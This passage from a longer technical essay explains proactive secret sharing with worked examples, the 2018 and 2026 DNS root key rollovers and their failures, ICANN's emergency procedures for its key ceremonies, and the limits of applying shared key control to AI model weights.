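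A holder may die before handing over their share. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had held a recovery share since 2010, died in April 2021, and his successor took over in 2022. For the yearly inventory, holders typically send IANA a photograph of their share together with a secret phrase that IANA has given them, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Holders should also bring the card containing their share to a ceremony every five years for testing or an update, because a photograph does not show that the card works. If more than one share is lost, IANA plans to split the recovery key again. Two losses would leave only the five shares needed to recover the key.

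### Refreshing shares

Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues showed in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995) how keyholders can replace all their shares without reconstructing the secret. The shares are points on a polynomial whose value at x = 0 is the secret. The keyholders add a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero, which changes the shares but not the secret.

In the earlier example, the secret is 7 and any three of five keyholders can recover it. Suppose g(x) = 2x + x². All results are again remainders modulo 17.

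| Keyholder | Old share | Value of g | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 12 |

Keyholders 1, 3 and 5 still use the weights 4, 3 and 11. With their new shares they get 4 × 1 + 3 × 8 + 11 × 12 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 7. If a thief combines keyholder 1's old share with the new shares of keyholders 3 and 5, the sum is 4 × 15 + 3 × 8 + 11 × 12 = 216, and the remainder is 12 instead of 7.

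The thief cannot correct the error without knowing g. Two old shares are consistent with every possible secret, and so are two new ones. Combining the two pairs does not rule out any secret, because the old and new polynomials have only the secret in common.

Anyone who knew g could convert old shares into new ones, so the keyholders create it together.

1. Each keyholder draws a random polynomial with no constant term and privately sends every other keyholder its value at their number. If three of them drew 5x + 9x², 6x + 12x² and 8x + 14x², and the other two drew only zeros, the total would be 19x + 35x², which is 2x + x² modulo 17.
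2. The keyholders check what they receive with Feldman's method. For the total, the published values are 8² = 64 and 8¹ = 8. Keyholder 2 confirms that 8⁸ and 64² × 8⁴ are both 61 modulo 103. Because the check has no place for a constant term, nobody can slip one in and change the secret.
3. Everyone adds the values to their old share. Multiplying the old published values by the new ones updates the public record, but the public key remains 72.
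4. Once a test shows that the new shares work, everyone deletes the old shares and the values that produced the new ones.

The key can be lost if keyholders delete their old shares before enough of the group has received new ones. Suppose a group of seven needs five shares to use the key, and four keyholders switch to new shares and delete their old ones before the other three have received theirs. The group then has four new shares and three old ones. Neither set is large enough, so the key is lost.

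### Theft over many years

Refreshing the shares defends against a thief who collects them slowly. Suppose that any three of seven keyholders can use a key, and that a thief has a 5 per cent chance a year of stealing each share, independently of the rest. Without a refresh, the thief has a 40 per cent chance of stealing any particular share within ten years, and a 58 per cent chance of stealing at least three. If the keyholders refresh once a year, the thief has to steal three shares within the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to 3.7 per cent. With monthly refreshes, it falls to about 0.03 per cent.

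These figures assume that each refresh also ends the thief's access to keyholders' computers. A thief who still controls a keyholder's computer will receive the new share too. Keyholders therefore need to clean or replace their equipment before a refresh, or keep the shares in devices that the thief can't read. A computer that is compromised during the refresh counts towards the thief's total for the periods before and after it. The refresh also doesn't protect against a single event that exposes a whole quorum, such as a malicious software update.

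### Replacing a lost share

Herzberg and colleagues also found a way to restore a lost share, which a group could use after a keyholder dies. If keyholder 2's new share, 7, is lost, the others cannot simply send their own shares to the successor, because the successor could then calculate the secret.

Keyholders 1, 3 and 5 instead jointly create a random polynomial that is zero at x = 2, such as x² + x − 6, and add its values to their shares before sending them. They add 13, 6 and 7, so the successor receives 14, 14 and 2. Interpolating at x = 2 instead of x = 0 changes the weights to 11, 5 and 2. The weighted sum is 11 × 14 + 5 × 14 + 2 × 2 = 228, which leaves a remainder of 7, the lost share. Interpolating the same three numbers at x = 0 gives 1, but the successor learns nothing about the secret from this because the added polynomial's value at x = 0 is random.

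Keyholders who were offline during a refresh can catch up in the same way. But if a thief has the old card, the thief and the successor now have the same share. The group should therefore refresh its shares after restoring one.

### Moving the key to a new group

A refresh keeps the number of keyholders and the threshold the same. Resharing can change both, and can transfer the key to entirely different people. Each member of a quorum of the old keyholders treats their own share as a secret and splits it among the new keyholders under the new threshold.

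Suppose keyholders 1, 3 and 5 want to hand over to four people, any two of whom should be able to act. The old keyholders' refreshed shares are 1, 8 and 12. Because the new threshold is two, they use straight lines, in this case 1 + 6x, 8 + 2x and 12 + 4x. Each old keyholder sends every newcomer one value from their line, and each newcomer combines the three values using the old weights, 4, 3 and 11.

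| Newcomer | From keyholder 1 | From keyholder 3 | From keyholder 5 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

Newcomer 1, for instance, calculates 4 × 7 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 16 = 234, or 13 modulo 17. The four new shares lie on the line 7 + 6x, which equals the old secret, 7, at x = 0. Newcomers 1 and 4 can confirm that the secret is unchanged by using their weights, 7 and 11, to calculate 7 × 13 + 11 × 14 = 245, or 7 modulo 17. In practice they would make a test signature instead of revealing the secret.

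If an old keyholder split a false share, the newcomers would hold shares of a different key. They can catch this by checking that the published value for the constant term of each old keyholder's line matches the public value of that keyholder's share. For keyholder 3, both should be 8⁸, which is 61 modulo 103.

A higher threshold works the same way but uses polynomials of higher degree. People who check signatures do not have to do anything, because the public key never changes.

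### Old shares that survive

The unchanged key is also the main weakness of both methods. Old shares cannot be combined with new ones, but a complete quorum of old shares still produces the key. The original shares of keyholders 1, 3 and 5 give 7 after any number of refreshes and handovers. If a group raises its threshold from three to five, three former keyholders who kept their old shares can still use the key together.

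The scheme therefore relies on people to delete their shares when they leave, and like a dealer, they can't prove they have done so. A former keyholder may no longer care what happens to the key, and an honest one may have forgotten a backup on an old laptop. Enough people must delete their shares that fewer than t remain, which means at least five people in a 3 of 7 group.

If each of seven former keyholders has an independent 20 per cent chance of keeping a copy of their share, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least three copies survive, enough to use a key with a threshold of three. If the old threshold was five, the chance that enough copies survive is only 0.5 per cent. In the 3 of 7 group, after all seven keyholders have been replaced three times, the chance that at least one former group could still use the key rises to 38 per cent.

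A group can lower this risk by keeping shares in hardware that doesn't release them and destroying the old devices in front of witnesses. This is good evidence that the shares on those devices are gone, but it doesn't rule out copies made before the shares were loaded. If the group doubts that enough people deleted their shares, it has to replace the key itself, and everyone who relies on it then has to accept the new one.

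## Replacing the key: the DNS root rollovers of 2018 and 2026

IANA can create a new root key in an afternoon, but getting the world's resolvers to accept it takes far longer. Each resolver must store the new key as trusted before IANA stops signing with the old one, and IANA has no list of the resolvers or access to them.

Changing a key is easier for the owner of an ordinary domain. When the key for example.de changes, the registry for .de publishes a fingerprint of the new one, and resolvers pick it up within days at most. The root has no parent, so resolvers get its new key from a software update, from an administrator who installs it by hand, or by an automatic method. *Trust Anchor Update* (StJohns, 2007) sets out the automatic method, which engineers usually call RFC 5011 after the number of the standard. A router that sat in a warehouse throughout the transition has only the old key,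 and may need a working DNS lookup to fetch the update that would repair it.

### How a resolver learns the new key

Under RFC 5011 the old key introduces its successor. The dates below are IANA's for the current rollover.

1. The root's operators add the new KSK to the root's published set of keys, and the old KSK signs the whole set. This happened on 11 January 2025.
2. A resolver that trusts the old key checks the signature, notes the new key and starts a 30-day timer. It keeps fetching the set while it waits. If a validly signed set arrives without the new key, the resolver cancels the timer.
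3. If the new key is still there after 30 days, the resolver makes it a trust anchor. From 10 February 2025, resolvers that follow the standard trusted both keys.
4. The operators switch to signing the set with the new key alone, as they did on 11 October 2026.
5. The operators publish the old key with a mark that revokes it. The old key has to sign this set too, so that nobody without it can revoke it. Resolvers that see the mark stop trusting the key at once. IANA plans to do this on 11 January 2027 and to remove the key on 22 March.

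The standard sets a 30-day wait for resolvers but, as Hardaker (2018) notes, deliberately includes no guidance for the people who publish keys. They need to wait longer than 30 days because an attacker who controls a resolver's traffic can replay an old set of keys, without the new one, until its signature expires, which at the root can take up to 21 days. The resolver's timer would then start up to three weeks late, and an operator who switched keys after 30 days would lock the resolver out. The minimum safe wait at the root is therefore about 51 days, plus some allowance for the time between fetches. IANA gave 21 months, mostly to accommodate machines that do not follow the standard and need a person or a software update to install the new key.

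### What a thief could do with the old key

A resolver can't verify whether a new key comes from IANA or from someone who has stolen the old one. A thief could sign a key set that includes their own key and feed it to a victim's resolver for 30 days. The resolver would then trust the thief's key, and keep trusting it after IANA revoked the stolen one.

The waiting period is the main defence. Any genuine key set that reaches the resolver during that time cancels the timer, because it lacks the thief's key. The thief therefore has to control the resolver's traffic without a break for a month. A government or an internet provider could do that to resolvers on its own network, but a criminal elsewhere would struggle. The wait also gives IANA a month to react, if anyone notices the theft.

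A thief could instead use the stolen key to revoke that same key. Under the standard, a resolver that loses its only root trust anchor this way treats the root as unsigned and stops checking signatures. This is one reason to keep a standby key that resolvers already trust. StJohns designed the method to survive the theft of all but one of the trusted keys, since the operators can revoke the stolen keys and continue with the remaining one. But until they do, a thief with any one of the keys can forge root data, so a standby key also adds another key that thieves could steal and use.

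The old key could therefore still do harm after the switch in October 2026. It remains a valid trust anchor until it is revoked, and the revocation will take effect only on resolvers that process it. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, a post on Verisign's blog, about 3.5 per cent of the resolvers that reported their keys in July 2026 still listed the root's first key, which IANA had revoked in January 2019.

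### The first rollover

ICANN originally planned to give three months' notice of the key change. IANA generated the second root key in October 2016 and published it in the root in July 2017, and it was to take over on 11 October 2017. People involved feared that in the worst case 13 per cent of internet users would be unable to look up names.

In the months before the switch, Verisign began to collect a new kind of data, the reports that newer resolvers send about which keys they trust. These resolvers include the keys' identification numbers in queries to the root servers. For instance, a query for the name _ta-4f66-9728 comes from a resolver that trusts the keys of 2017 and 2024, whose numbers are 20326 and 38696, or 4f66 and 9728 in hexadecimal.

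Some resolvers reported only the old key. The reports were hard to interpret, because other resolvers listed keys that the root had never used, and some addresses reported the new key and then only the old one, which can happen when several resolvers share an address. ICANN suspended the rollover in September 2017. APNIC's *The uncertainty of measuring the DNS* (2018) used the episode to ask whether anyone can accurately measure a system this complex.

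Waiting carried little risk, since nobody had reason to think that the old key was compromised. ICANN and Verisign used the year to contact resolver operators, and developers who had neglected to add the new key to their software. The switch took place on 11 October 2018, and ICANN soon reported minimal disruption and no problem serious enough to justify reversing it. At the time, ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages, according to APNIC Labs.

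Wessels (2019), in *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, reports that after the rollover, requests for the root's keys rose to 75 times their earlier level and made up about 7 per cent of all traffic at Verisign's root servers. They fell only when the old key was removed from the root zone in March 2019. The servers coped, but no one preparing for the rollover had predicted the increase.

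### The second rollover

ICANN meant to replace the key again after three years. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies in 2021, and then IANA had to abandon its 2023 key because the maker of its HSMs was leaving the market. As a result, the second key was in use for almost as long as the first.

| | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
| IANA generated the new key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
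| New key appeared in the root | July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| New key began signing | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Notice | 15 months (3 planned) | 21 months |
| Revocation of the old key | 11 January 2019 | Planned for 11 January 2027 |
| Removal of the old key | 22 March 2019 | Planned for 22 March 2027 |
| Old key's time in service | 8 years and 3 months | 8 years |

Two groups tried to measure beforehand how many resolvers were ready, and got very different results. Verisign again counted the signals that resolvers send to the root servers. A post by Verisign's Duane Wessels and ICANN's Roy Arends describes a steep rise in trust in the new key in February 2025, as the 30-day timers ran out. After about 500 days the share had passed 95 per cent, following almost the same curve as in the first rollover. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, put the share at about 98 per cent.

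These percentages give a resolver with one user the same weight as one with millions, and they leave out every resolver that sends no signals.

APNIC counted people instead. It buys online advertisements containing a script that makes each viewer's device look up test names. If a name contains "is-ta-38696", a resolver that supports the test gives a normal answer only if it trusts key 38696, and otherwise returns an error. For "not-ta-38696" it does the opposite. In April 2026, APNIC found that only 17 per cent of users behind resolvers that check signatures appeared to have the new key. When it added the second name as a cross-check, the figure fell to 12 per cent, while 7 per cent had resolvers that reported not trusting the key. Another APNIC estimate was that about 60 million people were behind such resolvers.

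The test relies on resolvers returning errors, which the DNS is built to work around. Suppose a device uses two resolvers, and both trust the new key but only the first supports the test. The first correctly returns an error for the "not-ta" name. The device then asks the second, which doesn't recognise the special name and answers normally, so APNIC can't count this user as ready. Huston expected no improvement before October and wrote that "we just don't know" how ready resolvers are in general.

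About 35 per cent of internet users are behind resolvers that check signatures. If only a fifth of those users had been ready for the switch, more than a quarter of the world's users would have lost their lookups. Nothing like this happened, so APNIC's low figures for trust must have come mostly from its measurement method. Verisign's high figure was closer to the truth, but it didn't show what would fail.

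### What failed in October 2026

The new key began signing at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. On 15 October, ICANN said it had completed the switch as planned but was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

Validation held steady worldwide, with scattered failures, including at a Bulgarian internet provider. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter report, mentions an administrator whose mail servers could no longer find signed domains, so email went undelivered. He blamed signature-checking servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older. Problems could also appear late, because resolvers may store the root's set of keys for up to two days. On the morning after the switch, Google's public resolver was still returning a set signed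 with the old key.

*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes the best-documented failure, in a home router. Niiranen tested his one-year-old ASUS router on 12 October. Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not, because they come from other addresses, which the router rejected. Those addresses worked through Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers, and through the router when he had it skip the signature check. ASUS had released the router's latest firmware on 31 August 2026, nearly 20 months after the new key appeared in the root, but included only the old key. Volunteers who maintain an alternative firmware for ASUS routers had added the new key in February.

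The router's DNS software does not use RFC 5011. Its maintainer prefers to have manufacturers deliver new keys in software updates, which works only if they remember to do it. Niiranen's router also sent its queries to Cloudflare instead of to the root servers, so Verisign's signals would hardly have revealed the problem. ASUS seems to leave signature checking off by default, which probably kept the number of affected users small. That default also means that the users who lost service had turned checking on for more protection, and their quickest fix was to turn it off again.

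### How often to replace the key

After the first rollover, some people wanted ICANN to make replacement routine and do it every year, according to slides from ICANN (2019). ICANN instead proposed replacing the key every three years. Generating a key and copying it to both sites would take three calendar quarters. The key would then spend at least seven quarters on standby, sign for twelve, and be revoked and destroyed over the final three. The whole cycle would last a little over six years.

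Frequent replacement limits how long an attacker has to work on a key and how long a stolen key stays useful. It also gives people practice and tests software, which may matter more. When rollovers are eight years apart, a manufacturer can design, sell and discontinue a router between them, and so never find out that it can't handle one. Most routers would go through at least one rollover while still in use if the interval were three years.

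However, each rollover cuts off some neglected equipment and gives the operators more chances to make a mistake. IANA's *Proposal for future Root Zone KSK rollovers* (2019) presents a three-year interval as a balance between keeping software adaptable and avoiding too much complexity. Yearly replacement with two years' notice would also be awkward, because the root would always have to publish at least two future keys alongside the current one.

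Several participants cared more about regularity than about the exact interval. April (2019), in *Thoughts on future KSK Rolls*, wanted a fixed schedule but left the interval open to debate. RSSAC (2020), the committee that advises ICANN on the root servers, put most weight on rollovers being "consistent, predictable and deliberate". The eight-year gap between the first two rollovers met none of these criteria, although ICANN could hardly have foreseen either cause of the delay.

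Paul M (2019), in *INPUT REQUESTED*, cited the flaw in Infineon's chips and argued that publishing a key two years before using it gives attackers two extra years to look for a weakness. He suggested a standby period of a year or a year and a half. Resolvers trust a standby key, so an attacker who broke one could use it immediately. But under the plan a key is public for at least 19 quarters before its revocation begins, and a one-year standby period would only reduce that to 16. This seems a small gain compared with having a spare key that nearly every resolver already trusts, which IANA would need if someone stole the active one.

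### A key that Microsoft should have retired

In 2023 a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, the signed statements that an online service accepts as proof that a user has logged in.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the theft and published its findings in 2024. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after the procedure contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that had been in use too long. A separate fault made the damage worse. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's email service also accepted it for companies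 and government departments.

Replacing this key should have been much easier than replacing the root's. Microsoft's services get their list of valid keys from Microsoft, so the company could have removed the old one without waiting for millions of other people to update their equipment. If it had done so on time, the stolen key would have stopped working two years before the attack. That might not have stopped Storm-0558, because Microsoft could not establish how the group got the key, and the group might have been able to steal its replacement too.

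Like Microsoft, ICANN halted a key replacement for fear of an outage, in 2017, but it used the pause to find out which resolvers weren't ready and replaced the key a year later. Microsoft's pause had no end date, and its key stayed valid until someone misused it.

### Changing the algorithm

Both root rollovers replaced one RSA key with another, so resolvers that had the new key could keep using the same software. For a change of algorithm, resolvers also need code for the new kind of signature. The operators have to sign all of the root's data with both algorithms during the transition, because DNSSEC requires signatures from every algorithm that appears among a zone's keys.

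In February 2026 ICANN proposed moving the root from RSA to ECDSA. The plan has five main stages.

1. In 2027 IANA generates an ECDSA KSK and copies it to both sites.
2. Verisign shortens its RSA ZSK from 2,048 to 1,536 bits to make room for a second signature in each answer.
3. For one quarter the root carries ECDSA signatures but not the matching public keys. If the keys came first, a resolver might combine them with stored records that have no ECDSA signature yet, and reject those records as incomplete.
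4. IANA publishes the ECDSA keys, and both algorithms sign everything for almost two years while resolvers learn the new trust anchor.
5. IANA revokes the RSA key, removes it 70 days later and destroys the last copies in 2030.

The second stage attracted the most criticism. DNS software now commonly limits answers to 1,232 bytes, and if an answer is longer, the resolver has to repeat its query over a slower type of connection. An RSA signature from a 2,048-bit key takes 256 bytes. The shorter RSA key would reduce that to 192 bytes and the ECDSA signature would add 64, so answers would grow only by the second signature's label. Verisign calculated that 1 to 5 per cent of answers would still be too long.

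ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) covers 12 submissions. Four commenters objected that 1,536 bits is not a standard key size and that it lowers the ZSK's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each bit of strength lost halves an attacker's work, so the shorter key would be between 65,000 and four million times easier to break. ICANN replied that each ZSK is exposed for only about 110 days, too short a time for anyone to break it with current capabilities. The time limit protects the root because the KSK's approval of each ZSK expires. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) accepted the shorter key on the same grounds but asked for an independent estimate of what an attack would cost, which ICANN's list of next steps doesn't include.

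Some commenters wanted Verisign to change the ZSK's algorithm first, which would have avoided the shorter key. ICANN rejected this because it would break DNSSEC's rule about signing with every algorithm. Well-maintained resolvers would probably tolerate the violation, but ICANN did not want to rely on every old device doing the same.

There was also disagreement about using measurements to decide when to move to the next stage. In *SAC133* (Hardaker, 2026), the SSAC supported the change of algorithm but saw no technical reason for two years of double signing when RFC 5011 needs 30 days. It suggested ending that stage once enough resolvers reported the new key. Others wanted the revoked RSA key to stay in the root until the signals showed that few resolvers still relied on it. ICANN answered that many resolvers have keys that must be changed by hand, and that in 2019 the signals suggested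 reliance on the old key had fallen, but traffic then crept back up. The second rollover supports ICANN's caution, since the ASUS router would not have appeared in the signals.

ICANN is keeping the plan unchanged, but it has promised to publish criteria for delaying a stage and software that lets developers simulate each stage. It also noted that no makers or operators of resolvers had commented. This is a serious gap, because the failures in 2026 came from resolvers.

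The move to ECDSA won't be the last change of algorithm, because NIST's planned 2035 cut-off for quantum-vulnerable methods covers ECDSA as well as RSA. If the next change also takes four years, ICANN will have to begin it by about 2031, soon after finishing this one. Choosing a successor is difficult because even the smallest ML-DSA signature is almost twice the size limit for an entire DNS answer.

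ML-DSA may not last for decades either. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, which involve regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that solves some problems of this kind much faster than before. A panel of cryptographers concluded that it does not break ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. Whatever method the root adopts next, its operators may have to abandon it sooner than they planned. They will manage that better if they and the makers of resolvers have replaced keys every few years than if their last attempt was eight years earlier.

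## When keyholders, equipment or buildings are unavailable

IANA could postpone both rollovers when something went wrong because the old key still worked, but it can't postpone the quarterly signing for long because the root's signatures expire. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers three emergencies: neither site can produce signatures in time, someone has stolen the KSK or worked it out from the public key, or every HSM has failed and nobody can use the KSK.

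| Emergency | Officers can attend | Officers cannot attend | Neither site is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature in time | Staff reschedule the ceremony or move it to the other site | Staff reschedule if they can, and otherwise use the officers' credentials without them | Staff create a temporary key elsewhere |
| Compromised key | Staff destroy the old key if possible and create a new one | The same, after drilling open the officers' boxes if there is no time to wait | Staff create a temporary key elsewhere |
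| Lost key | Recovery key share holders restore the key from its backup, or staff create a new one if the backup has failed | Staff create a temporary key if the recovery key share holders cannot attend either | Staff create a temporary key elsewhere |

Staff film these events, write attestations (signed statements of what happened) and check the hash of Verisign's request as usual. The procedure doesn't cover what to do about a lost key if the recovery key share holders can come but the officers can't.

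The steps for a compromised key also seem to be in the wrong order. Staff destroy the old key before they create the new one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), which has the same date as the procedure, requires IANA to revoke a stolen key, and IANA can't do that once staff have destroyed every copy. Staff would presumably sign the revocation first, but the procedure should tell them to.

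### Drilling the boxes

If the officers can't attend and the signatures would expire before they could, staff may drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes and use the credentials inside. When there is time, the procedure suggests that officers send their box keys to IANA instead, in tamper-evident packaging.

An HSM accepts credentials from a drilled box because it checks for three credentials, not three people. The 3 of 7 rule is therefore procedural, and the operator can break it. IANA's current practice statement, *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025), allows "variances" from the normal controls in a disaster. Management must consent to them, and IANA must document and communicate them, but no outsider has to agree. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) mentions two earlier cases in which officers resigned and their boxes had to be drilled.

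Under ICANN's 2020 practice statement, separating the roles is meant to keep the chance of finding a group able to collude below one in a million if 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest. On the same assumption, there is a 0.38 per cent chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest. Removing the officers from the calculation therefore raises the limit about 270-fold, to roughly one in 3,800. Even that figure is optimistic, because the remaining people all answer to the same management.

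Staff would find it hard to drill the boxes without being detected. The doors and cameras keep records, and the officers would find their locks ruined at their next visit, though that could be six months away because each site normally hosts two ceremonies a year. Davies explains that the designers worried mainly about undetected access, because ICANN can replace the KSK after a break-in it knows about. But an emergency replacement takes at least a month, during which a thief could use the old key.

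The 5 of 7 rule for the recovery shares is harder to get around, because the holders keep their shares outside the buildings. If too few holders are available, the procedure is for staff to abandon the old key and create a new one. The officers' credentials may be enough to clone the key on the newer Luna HSMs, so staff who drilled three boxes could copy the key as well as sign with it.

### A key that resolvers do not trust yet

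If both buildings are unusable, staff create a temporary key in an HSM somewhere else, which they can do without the officers. Resolvers reject the new key's signatures until their operators install it. This makes the key much harder to abuse than credentials from drilled boxes, which can produce signatures that are valid everywhere immediately. But the need to wait for operators also makes the temporary key much less useful in an emergency.

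The rollover plan gives IANA 48 hours to publish an interim trust anchor and requires that resolver operators get at least 30 days' notice before the root depends on it. Suppose staff discover at a ceremony on the last permitted day, 33 days before the new quarter, that the key is lost. They would have one day to spare, or about twelve counting the overlap at the end of the last signature. ASUS shipped routers without the new key even after 21 months' notice, so a month's notice would leave far more equipment out of date. An accepted consequence of the plan is that any resolver will stop working if its operator fails to update it.

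If the old key is lost, it can't be used to introduce its successor, so people would have to install the new key by hand. The practice statement says that IANA would mark the lost key as revoked after ten days, but this is impossible without the private key, as the rollover plan points out.

A standby key that resolvers already trust would avoid most of this trouble. Davies raised the idea in 2020 and said IANA would have to store it separately from the main key, so that one disaster could not destroy both keys. Until January 2027, the old root key can serve as a standby if all the Lunas fail, but IANA keeps it in the same two buildings as the new key.

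### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before ceremony 40, ICANN was replacing the locks on the two safes in El Segundo because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. The first replacement went smoothly, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers. On the second safe, which contained the HSMs, the lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move. Staff at first had to consider whether the controller had dialled the combination wrongly.

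IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) told users that DNSSEC would continue without interruption and named the Virginia site as a fallback. A locksmith then drilled for about 20 hours over two days. He had expected the job to take a few hours, but the drilling triggered the lock's anti-burglary defences. Davies worried about whether the locksmith had the stamina to finish, and whether tired people in a windowless room would keep getting along.

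The officers had flights home, so ICANN also risked losing the quorum. Three of them stayed, and ICANN held the ceremony on Saturday 15 February, three days late but within the 28 February limit set by IANA's rules. The drilling got through a physical barrier without bypassing the 3-of-7 rule, because the officers were there with their own keys.

### A ceremony without the officers in the room

Ceremony 41 was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020. By March the pandemic had made it doubtful that three officers could get there. The two sites had always been suitable for an emergency ceremony without a quorum, but Davies acknowledged that month in *Root KSK Updates* that the conditions for holding one "have not been well defined". ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) of a Board meeting on 16 April set out four options to be tried in order.

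1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Choose a date when all three of the Virginia site's US-based officers could attend, with no margin if one fell ill.
3. If that could not happen by 8 May, hold the ceremony in El Segundo with only staff from the Los Angeles area.
4. If that could not happen by 19 June, stop signing the root, with the Board's approval.

The last option would have meant persuading operators around the world to switch off signature checking, because a resolver with a root trust anchor rejects an unsigned root. ICANN saw a high risk of widespread outages and perhaps fatal damage to trust in DNSSEC. If it did nothing, signature checks would start to fail in July.

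ICANN chose the third option. IANA revised its recovery procedure on 7 April, 16 days before the ceremony, and added a section on signing further ahead. ICANN had consulted the officers, the auditor and several mailing lists. But the committee that approves such changes is made up of people from ICANN and PTI, and it did not have to ask for public comments. Being able to change emergency rules this quickly helps an operator adapt, but it also means the rules constrain the operator less.

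Four of the seven El Segundo officers sent in their box keys, one more than the ceremony needed. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, they wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags, which staff opened only during the ceremony so the officers could see that nobody had touched the keys. Each key went to a different employee. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the seven people in the room were all staff. The officers followed by video and could interrupt.

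The HSM signed keys for three quarters, up to March 2021. ICANN held back the signatures for the last two of the three quarters and released them to Verisign on the normal schedule. It had first planned to cover six months but extended this to nine after hearing from the community. Staff also postponed everything that could wait, including introducing a new HSM and replacing two officers.

Asking the officers to send their keys gave them a choice that drilling the boxes would not have. But it gave them little control, because staff could still have drilled the boxes if too many officers had refused.

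*KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020) announced the same exceptional format for February 2021, with seven local staff and signatures for another three calendar quarters. In October 2021 ICANN went back to signing for a single quarter, but IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 43* (2021) still records minimal in-person attendance.

### The objection from the mailing list

When Davies described the plan on a mailing list for DNS operators in March 2020, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Davies (2020) asked what specifically worried him, since ICANN might have no alternative. Myasoedov answered that staff could perform any operation with the key without the representatives, and that only the representatives' presence gave people a reason for confidence.

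Davies replied that he hoped confidence did not depend on the representatives alone, and pointed to the broadcasts, audits and published records. If people thought everything depended on the representatives, he said, ICANN had explained its other controls badly or needed to do more. Lansing (2020) saw mainly a problem of perception. He preferred to avoid drilling a safe because of the images it brings to mind, but thought drilling might be the most practical solution.

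Davies is right that a remote officer can check most of what an officer in the room can, such as the bag numbers and the hash of Verisign's request. But footage and audits only help people detect misuse, whereas an officer who holds the only key to a box can prevent it by staying away or walking out. At ceremony 41 the officers could object, but staff already had everything they needed to carry on. Myasoedov identified a real loss of control, even if his prediction was too gloomy. People still volunteer as officers, and there is little sign that operators trust the root less.

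### Override or deadlock

The override lets ICANN's management use the key without any of the officers if it declares an emergency, even a false one. This risk is accepted because a deadlock would let the root's signatures expire and break lookups worldwide. Misuse would also be serious, but would probably leave traces.

The override could be made harder to abuse and still work. The operator currently decides for itself whether its outside keyholders are unavailable. IANA could instead require some outsiders, such as the recovery key share holders, to confirm this by video before anyone starts drilling. They would not have to travel, and the signatures already generated normally leave weeks to reach them.

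Threshold signatures might have made the override unnecessary in 2020, because the officers could have signed from home. They were healthy and willing to take part, and the only obstacle was the location of their credentials. Davies asked afterwards whether the root should rely more on "logical sharing" and less on bringing people together. Logical sharing would also require a kind of key that the officers can conveniently share.

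Deadlock is better than an override when the group can wait and a wrong action would be irreversible. The cryptologists' association could vote again after losing its 2025 election result. An override would have avoided a second vote, but whoever controlled the override could have read the votes in every election. The same reasoning applies to a key that decrypts a dangerous file, since nobody can take the contents back, and perhaps to AI compute, where stopping may be the safer default.

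A group that prefers deadlock should not rely on a promise like the one that protects the officers' boxes, because an organisation that stores all the credentials can access them whatever its rules are. The keyholders need to keep real shares in places the organisation doesn't control, and accept that if they lose too many, the key is permanently lost.

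## Shared control of AI model weights

Unlike a group that guards a dangerous file, an AI developer can't accept that nobody may ever open its model's weights again, because the chips that serve its customers need the weights to produce every word. This constant use is one of several differences between weights and a key like the DNS root's.

| | The root's signing key | The weights of a large model |
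|---|---|---|
| Size | About a kilobyte | About a terabyte |
| Frequency of use | A few minutes each quarter | All day, for every word of every answer |
| Exposure during use | One HSM in a guarded room | The memory of hundreds or thousands of chips |
| Must others accept the output? | Yes, resolvers check each signature | No, the user just reads the answer |
| Expiry | Each approved signature lasts at most 21 days | None |
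| Revocation | Resolvers stop trusting the key | Impossible for a copy outside the owner's control |
| Replacement | The new key makes the old one useless | Old copies keep working after a new model appears |

Signatures from a stolen signing key are useless once resolvers stop trusting the key. Revoking a stolen model would have no effect, because its answers are useful to the thief whether or not anyone else trusts the model.

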